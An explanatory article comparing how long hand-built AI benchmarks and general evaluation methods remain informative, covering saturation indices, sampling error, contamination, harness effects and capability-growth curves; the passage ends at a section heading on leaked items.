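# How long AI evaluation methods stay useful: general methods and hand-built benchmarks compared

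## What does it mean for an evaluation to remain useful, and what makes a method general?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, or how dangerous it might be. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and some also consult test results when deciding how much protection a model needs before release.

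A benchmark that the strongest AI systems fail one year may be nearly useless for comparing them the next. People can replace it with a hand-built, or bespoke, benchmark, writing or selecting the items one by one for a particular purpose. Or they can look for a general method, which is a procedure that keeps producing new, harder or different tests with little new human design for each. Whether general methods last longer depends a good deal on what "last" and "general" mean, and people use both words in several ways.

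### How items become a score

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models (the systems behind products such as ChatGPT) and described each by the phenomenon being measured, the task and the scoring metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer, and the metric is exact match with a reference answer. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer scores 0, and the benchmark score is the average.

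That average has a floor and a ceiling. If every question offers four options, a system that guesses blindly scores about 25%, and one that knows almost nothing scores about the same. The ceiling is 100% in principle but often lower in practice, because some reference answers are wrong and some graders reject good work.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, shows roughly how much lower. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it has 500 items, each based on an issue (a bug report or a request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the project's code so that a set of automatic tests passes. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and gave it up in February 2026, explaining its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and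 found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct code. About 16% of the whole benchmark is therefore defective, and a perfect programmer who had never seen the tests might score about 84%. This estimate is rough, because correct code can happen to pass a badly designed test and the unaudited problems may have flaws of their own. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* attributes such faults to the fact that programmers wrote the tests to check one specific change, not to define what any good solution must do.

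Then there is sampling noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from an imaginary, infinite pool of similar questions. What one wants to know is the average over the pool, and the benchmark score is only an estimate of it. When each item scores 0 or 1, the standard error of the estimate, roughly the typical size of the miss, is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

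where s is the score as a fraction and n the number of items. At a score of 80%, HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, has a standard error of about 3.1 points, while MATH, with 5,000, has one of about 0.6. Two models near 80% on HumanEval would have to lie almost nine points apart before a plain comparison of their averages could separate them with 95% confidence.

Comparing the models question by question narrows that margin, because the same items tend to be hard for different models. The margin is wider when items are related, as in DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Miller calculated a standard error for DROP three times as large as the naive formula gives. Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, recommends at least 1,000 items, because researchers will not put up with a score that fluctuates from one training checkpoint to the next. Bean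 and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

### Saturation, stagnation and the rest

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are close to the maximum and cannot be statistically distinguished, and it turns this definition into a numerical index. For example, in the results Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, five models scored between 98.0% and 99.3% on a simulated telecom customer-service test.

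Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the top models' scores are too close to separate but still some way below the ceiling. SWE-bench Verified looks like an example. In Anthropic's results, the three best models scored 80.9%, 80.8% and 80.0%. Those differences are well within the noise for 500 items, and about a fifth of the items remained unsolved. But if the real ceiling is near 84%, the benchmark is much closer to saturation. Before its audit, OpenAI saw the best score rise only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and wondered whether the models or the dataset caused the remaining failures. Akhtar and colleagues concede that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart, since few benchmarks have a known ceiling.

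Headroom is the gap between the best current performance and the highest performance a test can register. If the limit is 100%, the best model in Anthropic's table had 0.7 points of headroom on the telecom test and 31 on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles. As models improve, their scores on a fixed test tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is flat near the floor and the ceiling, so the last few points of headroom are less useful for measuring improvement than their number suggests.

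Contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. OpenAI compares training on SWE-bench Verified's problems and solutions to giving students the exam and its answers in advance. Contamination can happen without cheating, because answers circulate online and developers train on text from the web. Anthropic acknowledges that removing these answers from training data is an inexact process.

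Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. It is hard to establish for a capability such as mathematical reasoning, which is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes a check from social science, which is whether several benchmarks meant to measure mathematical reasoning give results that agree to some degree. Bean and colleagues give an example of how validity fails. Examiners who set a calculator-free exam such as the AIME, an American competition, choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on it does not predict how a model will handle large numbers.

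### Four uses, which end at different times

The useful life of a test is the time during which people can still use it to answer a question they built it for. One test can have several useful lives, because people use tests to rank the best models, track progress over years, decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and predict how useful a model will be in practice.

Ranking is usually the first use a benchmark loses, because it requires visible gaps between systems that are all very good. Several frontier models (the most capable models available at a given time) have passed 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without MMLU scores, while Indian developers still report them and get some of their best results on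 the exam. According to the same paper, a developer may also drop a benchmark for reasons other than its failure to separate top models. Still, MMLU can separate weaker models after it has stopped separating the strongest.

To track progress, a test must be hard enough that new models score below the ceiling and easy enough that old ones score above the floor, and it must stay the same over time. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly everything in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, when allowed 30 attempts per problem, and concluded that its current cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. Updating a test can also make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an update to the software that runs the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. After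 the update, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order, though Anthropic does not regard any of these differences as meaningful. One alternative to a fixed list of questions is to report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability such as 50%.

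A test that can no longer rank models may still be good evidence that a capability exists. That virology test is poor for ranking those two models, but the human experts who took it averaged 0.221, and both models score far above that under either version. This shows that a model can match an expert on such questions, and later models' scores won't change that.

For threshold decisions, by contrast, the developer often hopes to show that a capability is absent. Anthropic calls its tests for this "rule-out" evaluations, because the company can conclude that a model is below the threshold as long as it does badly on them. One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores that the company had set for a simple rule-out, though none of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed thought the model could do the job.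 The high scores didn't show that the model was dangerous, but they meant the tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's judgement then rested mainly on that survey. By September 2026 Anthropic had stopped running the automated research tasks for its newest model, since recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

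So a rule-out test stops being useful once models reach the pass mark, regardless of the maximum score. Passing proves that a model has the capability only if the test is valid. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards reached the range of concern on a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because the campaigns' targets were simulated.

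A benchmark score can diverge from practical usefulness even when there is plenty of headroom left. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the automatic tests. METR asked maintainers of the projects to review the code as they would any contribution. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the study covered four maintainers, three projects and 296 contributions. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed. METR does not treat this as a hard limit on what the agents could do, since a human programmer, unlike the agents, would get comments back and revise. Still, a score of 60% may not mean that an agent can do 60% of the work.

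Saturation can also be a good sign. Akhtar and colleagues note that if models reach the ceiling of a valid benchmark, they may have solved the task, in which case the benchmark has served its purpose.

### The exam and the exam paper

A school exam can keep the same format for decades, even though each paper is used once and then becomes practice material. Similarly, an evaluation method is a procedure for producing and scoring tests, and it can stay useful longer than any single test it produces.

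A method may be able to renew a test without being able to make it harder, or the reverse. The USAMO, the American mathematical olympiad for school students, is renewed every year. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that the 2026 exam opened on March 21, after the end of Claude Opus 4.8's training data, and takes this to rule out contamination. The model scored 96.7 on the exam, where its predecessor had scored 69.3, so after one generation of models only 3.3 points remained to be gained. Next year's exam will also be new, but unless the organisers make it harder, models will already have mastered its level of difficulty.

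### Three things that "general" can mean

People who call an evaluation general may mean that it measures a broad range of abilities, that new items are easy to produce, or that answers are easy to score. An evaluation can have one of these properties without the others, as three quite different tests show.

| Test | Breadth of what it measures | Producing new items | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A multiple-choice exam such as MMLU | Wide: 57 subjects | Slow: people must write or collect questions and check the answers | Nearly free: compare one letter with the key |
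| Logic puzzles that a program generates | Narrow: one kind of reasoning | Nearly free: run the program again | Nearly free: the program knows the solution |
| Code that project maintainers review | One occupation, but many skills within it | Moderate: projects keep receiving new issues, but somebody must prepare each one | Expensive: an expert reads every answer |

The exam is general in breadth and scoring but bespoke in its items. The puzzle family is bespoke in breadth but general in its items. The code review looks bespoke mainly because of its scoring. Replacing the maintainers with automatic tests would make it much more general, since the same kind of item would become easy to grade at scale. But the tests would measure something different. By METR's count, maintainers would reject about half of the work that passes them.

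Breadth has a similar drawback. Wei discusses systems in which people make any request they like, see two models' answers, and vote for the better one. The votes combine into a single number, but it is unclear how much of that number reflects correctness and how much style.

Most real benchmarks mix these properties. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% had items that the builders wrote by hand, 42.6% reused items from earlier benchmarks, and 31.2% had items that a language model generated. These groups overlap because only about a third of the benchmarks relied on a single source. For scoring, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, 17.1% used a model judge (a language model that scores another model's output), and 13.0% used human ratings. "General" and "bespoke" are therefore the ends of a range, and a benchmark can be near one end for its items and near the other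 for its scoring. The production of new items matters most to a method's lifetime, because it allows the method to continue after one of its tests is no longer useful. Quick scoring matters almost as much, because generating a thousand new problems an hour helps little if an expert needs a day to grade each answer.

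## How long have AI benchmarks lasted, and which kinds have lasted longest?

A large share of AI benchmarks never came into regular use, and many of the rest stopped showing progress within a few years. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) provides the broadest evidence for the period before ChatGPT, with a survey of 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing.

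### Benchmarks before 2022

The survey drew on Papers With Code, a public website where researchers logged benchmark results. Ott and colleagues sorted the benchmarks into 947 tasks, such as question answering and image classification, and traced how the record score on each benchmark changed over time. Much of this took manual work, partly because some metrics, such as accuracy, rise when a system improves, while others, such as error rate, fall. For 87 metrics in the database, higher scores seemed to be better in some cases and lower scores in others.

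A bigger problem was that, for most benchmarks, nobody had worked out the best achievable score. The survey therefore measured each improvement against the benchmark's own history:

r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record)

Suppose a benchmark opens at 60% and the record later moves to 75% and then 80%. The first improvement accounts for 15 of the 20 points gained, so it has r = 0.75, and the second has r = 0.25. Using r makes very different metrics comparable, but it doesn't show how much of the task remains unsolved.

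Only 654 of the benchmarks had enough history to show a trend, meaning at least five entries over at least a year. They produced 1,079 curves, because some benchmarks have several metrics. A self-organising map, a kind of neural network that groups similar curves, sorted them into three clusters. In 460 curves (43%), the record kept rising, as it did for years on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. In 378 (35%), it rose quickly and then hardly moved. In the other 241 (22%), it stayed almost flat for a long time and then jumped.

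The 35% can include benchmarks that AI systems had not solved, because the researchers stretched every curve to run from 0 to 1 before clustering, which makes a benchmark stuck at 60% look the same as one stuck at 99%. A record can also stop improving because the methods available at the time were inadequate, or because researchers had moved on to something else. The curves that eventually jumped must have looked much like the flat ones until then, so a flat curve is weak evidence that a benchmark is finished.

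Neglect was at least as common as saturation. Only 1,935 of the 3,765 benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates. Part of the shortfall comes from missing data. Ott and colleagues read a sample of 365 papers that cited 20 randomly chosen datasets, and estimated that Papers With Code included only about a third of the record-setting results. But researchers also strongly favoured a few benchmarks. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% were used in as many papers as all the rest combined.

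The survey compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 that hardly anyone used. Seven of the popular datasets, but none of the unpopular ones, had their own public leaderboard. The popular datasets also tended to cover more kinds of task and to contain more than one sub-benchmark. Ott and colleagues concluded that builders should combine several sub-benchmarks, partly because a model specialised for one narrow task would then be less likely to saturate the whole benchmark. Their extreme example was BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from many contributors.

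Akhtar and colleagues left BIG-Bench out of their 2026 study of saturation because it had no sufficiently current leaderboard, although BIG-Bench Hard, a harder selection of its tasks, did qualify. So covering many tasks may slow a benchmark's saturation, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep running it.

The survey also found that researchers began setting frequent records in image classification around 2013 and were still doing so in 2021. In language processing, by contrast, many of the newer benchmarks neared saturation soon after release. Benchmark builders often responded with a successor, such as the second version of VQA, a test of questions about pictures.

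### Five recent score histories

Since then, builders have tried to make hand-built benchmarks that would stay hard for longer. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. ARC-AGI is a series of tests from the foundation ARC Prize, meant to measure how efficiently an AI system picks up unfamiliar skills. Humanity's Last Exam consists of difficult questions written by experts in many academic subjects.

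| Benchmark | At launch or soon after | Later scores | Changes that affect the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025: about 5% | September 2026: 97.6% | 50 problems at launch; 43 in the corrected set of June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 2020: 0% | 2024: 5%, then 75.7% in December; July 2026: 97.5% | The December 2024 model reached 87.5% with far more computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025: below 10% | February 2026: 69% | Harder puzzles than in ARC-AGI-1 |
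| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026: 0.5% | July 2026: 30.2%; September 2026: 62.7% or 99.9% | Interactive games instead of puzzles; the two September scores come from different test software |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025: below 10% | Around the end of 2025: about 38% | About 3,000 questions at launch, 2,500 later |

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports both Tier 4 scores. The later score is from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which then solved the one remaining problem in the set that no AI system had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch.

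But the two scores come from different sets. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some correct answers to the original 50 problems may have been marked wrong, so part of the rise could come from the corrections. That part can't be large, because the best model at launch solved only two or three problems. When FrontierMath's three easier tiers launched in November 2024, the best models scored below 2%. A model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 presumably has little room to improve on those tiers either.

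The score for Humanity's Last Exam is reconstructed from two numbers in a paper by Akhtar and colleagues. They report a gap of 11.4 points between the first and fifth models, and their formula gives a standard error of 9.26 points for that gap. Those numbers fit a best score of about 38% and a fifth-best of about 26%. They would also fit 74% and 62%, but no model had reached 74% when the first version of the paper appeared in February 2026. The ARC-AGI-2 score comes from the results Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. Both scores are several generations of models old, and current models probably do better.

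ARC-AGI-1 seems to have lasted longest, since the best systems took more than six years to get near its ceiling. For most of that time it was of little use for ranking language models, because they all scored near zero. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's announcement of December 2024. Then an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 75.7%. In slides from June 2026, Akhtar and colleagues use ARC-AGI-1 as their example of stagnation that a breakthrough resolved. The low scores were still informative, because they showed a persistent failure on puzzles that people find manageable. But a benchmark's age overstates how long it was useful for telling good models apart.

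According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the first two versions of ARC-AGI measured passive fluid intelligence, while ARC-AGI-3 requires an AI agent to adapt to new interactive environments. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to explore each game, infer the goal and plan its moves. People can solve all the games, but the best frontier model at launch scored 0.5%. About half a year later, the benchmark was close to saturation under one of the two ways of running it.

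The two ways differ in the harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work. Changing the harness had a larger effect than changing how much the model reasoned:

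| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, for $37,317 | 98.4%, for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6%, for $48,090 | 98.4%, for $19,285 |

With the Standard harness, the benchmark still separates these four settings and has 37 points of headroom, but with the other harness it barely separates them. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) describes the second harness as OpenAI's own. OpenAI had complained about the official software in July. It reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

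A standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model is run the same way. The higher score is more useful for finding out what a model can do when its developer sets it up well. By that score, ARC-AGI-3 lasted about half a year.

By November 2026 developers were advertising their models with other tests. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6 Astra's successor to 17 November. The blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists nine benchmarks from OpenAI's charts, including Agents' Last Exam, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 and the legal test Harvey-LAB-AA v1.1. The nine do not include FrontierMath, ARC-AGI or Humanity's Last Exam. This doesn't prove that the older tests are useless, because companies choose charts that make their products look good. But eight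 of the nine names include a version number, which suggests that the builders expect to revise their tests.

### An index of saturation

Five famous benchmarks are too few to show which kinds last. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, had clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard, and used only text. They then added some widely cited benchmarks and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual ones.

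That left 60 benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old. A team of 23 researchers annotated them, and the analysis covers 14 properties, including age, number of items, language, answer format, who made the items, and whether the test data are public.

To decide which benchmarks were saturated, the study compares the best model's score with the fifth-best. Call these scores s₁ and s₅, as fractions, and let n be the number of items. The calculation has three steps:

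SE = √( [ s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅) ] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two models' scores, and R is that gap divided by SE. If the two models have the same score, R is 0 and the saturation index S is 1. As the gap grows, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an S of 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high.

The first line uses √n where the ordinary formula has n, so a benchmark with 400 items is treated as if it had 20, and one with 10,000 as if it had 100. The sample includes benchmarks with a few dozen items and others with hundreds of thousands, and this change is meant to keep the largest ones from looking unsaturated merely because of their size.

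This choice matters a great deal. Take a benchmark on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 85%:

| Items in the benchmark | Items counted in the formula | Standard error of the gap | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 10.4 points | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.7 points | 1.07 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 400 | 2.3 points | 2.14 | 0.01 |

The first row counts as highly saturated and the last as hardly saturated, though both describe the same models with the same scores on the same 400 items. With the full item count, the gap would be statistically significant by the usual test, which requires an R of about 1.96.

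### What the 60 benchmarks had in common

By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Older benchmarks seemed somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest.

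Larger benchmarks had lower indices. Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that considered the properties together, and age and number of items had the most consistent effects. Heavily cited benchmarks had higher indices, but they were also older, and popularity added little once the model accounted for age.

Several common precautions made no detectable difference to saturation. Private test sets, which builders keep secret to prevent contamination, saturated about as much as public ones, and benchmarks with open-ended answers saturated about as much as those with multiple choice or another closed format. Templated benchmarks, whose items follow a fixed pattern with the details changed, did not differ significantly from the rest. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were on average 16 months younger, which seems to explain most of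 the difference.

The only design choice linked to lower saturation was having experts write or select the items. Benchmarks made this way were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks, built by many paid or volunteer contributors, were more saturated, but they were also older.

If these results are right, a builder who wants a benchmark to last should hire experts, write many items, and worry less about secrecy and format, though some of this advice has better support than the rest.

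### Larger tests and finer measurement

The benefit of size is partly built into the index. In the worked example, increasing the benchmark from 400 to 10,000 items lowered S from 0.79 to 0.32 without any change in the models' scores. A study that uses this index would find that larger benchmarks are less saturated even if size had no effect on how fast models improve.

The benefit is partly real, because a larger sample can reveal smaller differences between models, but it doesn't give them more room to improve. If two models score 99.5% and 99.0%, the ordinary formula would separate them with 95% confidence given about 2,300 items. The better model would still have only half a point left to gain, and some of that may be faulty items. More items would therefore help people rank this year's models but wouldn't help them track progress over the next five years.

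Akhtar and colleagues checked how much their results depended on √n. When they used the full item count instead, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories. The effect is easy to see in the five examples for which they publish the details. The last column here repeats their calculation with the full count:

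| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth model | Published S | S with the full item count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

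The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less solid than findings about which benchmarks are more saturated than others. Using the full count would move LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from saturated to clearly unsaturated.

The full count isn't obviously the right one, though. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Most people would call that saturated, yet its index with the full count is only 0.14, because the index compares the first and fifth models, which are the extremes of a group. If five equally good models each answered a separate random sample of questions, luck alone would typically put the best and worst about 1.6 standard errors apart, which gives an S of about 0.07. In practice all the models answer the same questions, so the gap from luck is usually smaller. But the index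 can still rate a benchmark as unsaturated when the top five models are equally good, so it needs some correction, and the inflated error is a crude one.

Replacing n by √n is probably too large a correction for big benchmarks. It makes the standard error ten times as large for a benchmark with 10,000 items, while Miller's correction for the related questions in DROP made the standard error only three times as large.

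The index also leaves out half of the study's definition of saturation, that the top scores be close to the ceiling. The formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so the best model always counts as being at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index of the five examples, but its best models scored only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe this result as stagnation. The 29 "saturated" benchmarks therefore include both tests that models have nearly solved and tests on which the top models just have similar scores. The second kind may recover, as ARC-AGI-1 did for a time.

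A stricter scoring rule can separate strong models without adding questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

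Some of that wider spread comes from the arithmetic of requiring repeated successes. If the rule amounts to four successes in a row and the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 96% of the time passes 85% of the time, and one that succeeds 98% of the time passes 92% of the time. The gap grows from two points to seven without any new information about the models. But the stricter score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on a model unsupervised.

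### Age and survival

The age trend across the 60 benchmarks is weak, and Akhtar and colleagues say the raw trend is not statistically significant. The benchmarks are split into three age groups, so two or three of them could account for the whole difference between 42.9% and 54.5%. Age did have a consistent effect in their combined model, which explains 88% of the variation (R² = 0.88). But that model also uses the number of items to predict an index that is partly calculated from the number of items, so the close fit is less impressive than it sounds.

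Age probably matters more than this result suggests, since models improve and fixed tests don't. The way the study selected its benchmarks may partly explain why the difference was so small. Every benchmark needed a current leaderboard, and most had to appear in at least five developer reports since 2022. A benchmark released in 2017 and saturated by 2019 would probably have fallen out of use and been excluded, leaving only the older benchmarks that people still had some reason to run.

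A snapshot shows what share of benchmarks are saturated on one date, but not how long benchmarks last. A survival study would follow every benchmark from its launch, record when the top models first became too close to tell apart, and treat the lifespans of benchmarks still in use as unknown. Doctors study survival after an operation this way, because looking only at patients who still come to the clinic would make survival seem much better than it is. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their leaderboard snapshots can miss changes over time and recommend continuous data for future work.

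Even so, more than two-fifths of the benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated by the study's measure. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted half a year. Together, these results suggest that new benchmarks now often stop being useful for ranking frontier models in under two years, though the uncertainty about the index applies here too.

### Secrecy, format and expert authors

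The finding about private test sets rests on only four benchmarks. If four of the 60 benchmarks were picked at random, there would be about a 6% chance that none was saturated. So even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, the result would have missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Akhtar and colleagues' claim that secrecy is not sufficient is better supported, because secrecy prevents one cause of inflated scores but models can still get better at the task.

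The comparison of answer formats is stronger than the comparison of templates, because it covers 28 closed-ended and 31 open-ended benchmarks of similar age. The template comparison has groups of 14 and 46 benchmarks and a p-value of 0.10, so there could still be a real difference in either direction.

The case for expert curation is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The abstract presents expert curation as a cause of resilience, but in the body Akhtar and colleagues say only that expert-driven design may help, and that age remains a confounding factor because the curation groups differ in age. Experts may also write harder questions than crowdworkers do. If so, the benefit would come from difficulty, and a program that generated equally hard questions might do as well.

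One of their examples, ARC-AGI-1, is also out of date. They describe it as an expert-curated benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified score of 97.5% for that model in July 2026, and OpenAI's own table of September 2026 gives 98.5% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Those scores are about as close together as the top five on MATH-500. Experts also wrote FrontierMath Tier 4. Expertise may well have made both benchmarks last longer, but only by about a year for FrontierMath Tier 4, and scores on ARC-AGI-1 were near the bottom of the scale for most of its extra years.

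The most relevant comparison for general methods would be between hand-built benchmarks and those written by a program or a language model. Akhtar and colleagues found little saturation among fully synthetic benchmarks, but these benchmarks are recent, and the researchers draw no causal conclusion from them. A low saturation index at one year old is a mildly good sign, because many young benchmarks were already saturated, but it can't show that a benchmark will last five years.

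There is slightly more evidence about benchmarks that replace their items. The paper recommends regular updates and cites Dynabench, a platform where people keep writing new questions that current models get wrong, as resistant to saturation. The 60 benchmarks in the study don't include Dynabench, but they do include LiveBench, which had one of the highest indices even though its maintainers update it regularly to limit contamination. New questions of the same difficulty kept the answers out of training data but didn't distinguish the best models from one another.

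## Why does a fixed test stop being informative?

Leaked answers can't be the only reason tests stop being informative, since LiveBench did so despite regular updates. Scores can also cluster near the top because models really have improved, because developers have tuned them to that kind of test without seeing its items, or because the items models still fail are faulty and can't be passed fairly. These causes look much the same on a leaderboard, so to tell them apart, researchers write new items, alter old ones, or look for traces of the test in a model's output.

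### Growth in capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a model's score on a fixed benchmark with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the curve flattens towards 0% and 100% on either side.

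Suppose a benchmark is useful while the best model scores between 10% and 90%. These limits are arbitrary, but they make it possible to calculate how long the useful period lasts. Solving the formula for capability gives

C − D = ln( score / (1 − score) ) / a

At 90% the logarithm is ln 9, or about 2.197, and at 10% it is −2.197. Capability therefore has to grow by 4.39/a to move the score from one limit to the other. If the best models gain g units of capability a year, then

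time from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / (a × g) years

Ho and colleagues estimate growth at about 0.6 units a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019, sets the scale and has a slope of 1 by definition. For illustration, a benchmark five times as steep has a slope of 5, so its window is 4.39 / (5 × 0.6) = 1.46 years, or about 18 months. If growth doubled, the window would be about nine months.

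The rate of capability growth may already have doubled. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change, the best fit had capability growing by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. At a slope of 5, that would shorten the window in which scores rise from 10% to 90% from 30 months to 15. The change is uncertain, because the same method found an acceleration, on average, in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. But short windows do occur. On this curve, FrontierMath Tier 4's 14-month rise from about 5% to 97.6% implies a window of about nine months.

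Making every item harder raises D, which delays the window without lengthening it. With progress of 0.6 units a year, an extra 0.6 units of difficulty postpones saturation by a year, but scores also stay near the floor for longer at the start.

A test stays informative for longer when its items differ more in difficulty, because the score then rises more slowly as models improve. If all the items are equally hard, a model that can solve one can probably solve most of the others, so the score rises quickly once models reach that level. If instead the items are spread evenly over a range of difficulty, and a model solves exactly those below its own level, the score goes from 10% to 90% while capability crosses the middle 80% of the range. At 0.6 units of capability a year, this takes about 18 months for a range of 1.1 units, which is about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and about three years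 for a range twice as wide.

The wider range leaves fewer items near the level of the best models at any one time. If two models are 0.05 units apart, the better one solves about 45 more items on a test of 1,000 items spread over 1.1 units, but only about 23 more if the items are spread over 2.2 units. The wider test stays useful for longer but ranks models less precisely, unless its builder writes twice as many items.

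Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this for a single item. They write its power to distinguish the best models as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and φ is a hump-shaped function that peaks when the two are equal. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and represents how predictable the item has become, through leakage or through tuning. An item with z = 1 is worthless at any difficulty. This is a theoretical model, and Esposito and Zhang assume the shape of φ instead of estimating it, but it makes clear that an item can lose its value in two separate ways. Models can outgrow it, or they can get to know it.

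### Leaked items

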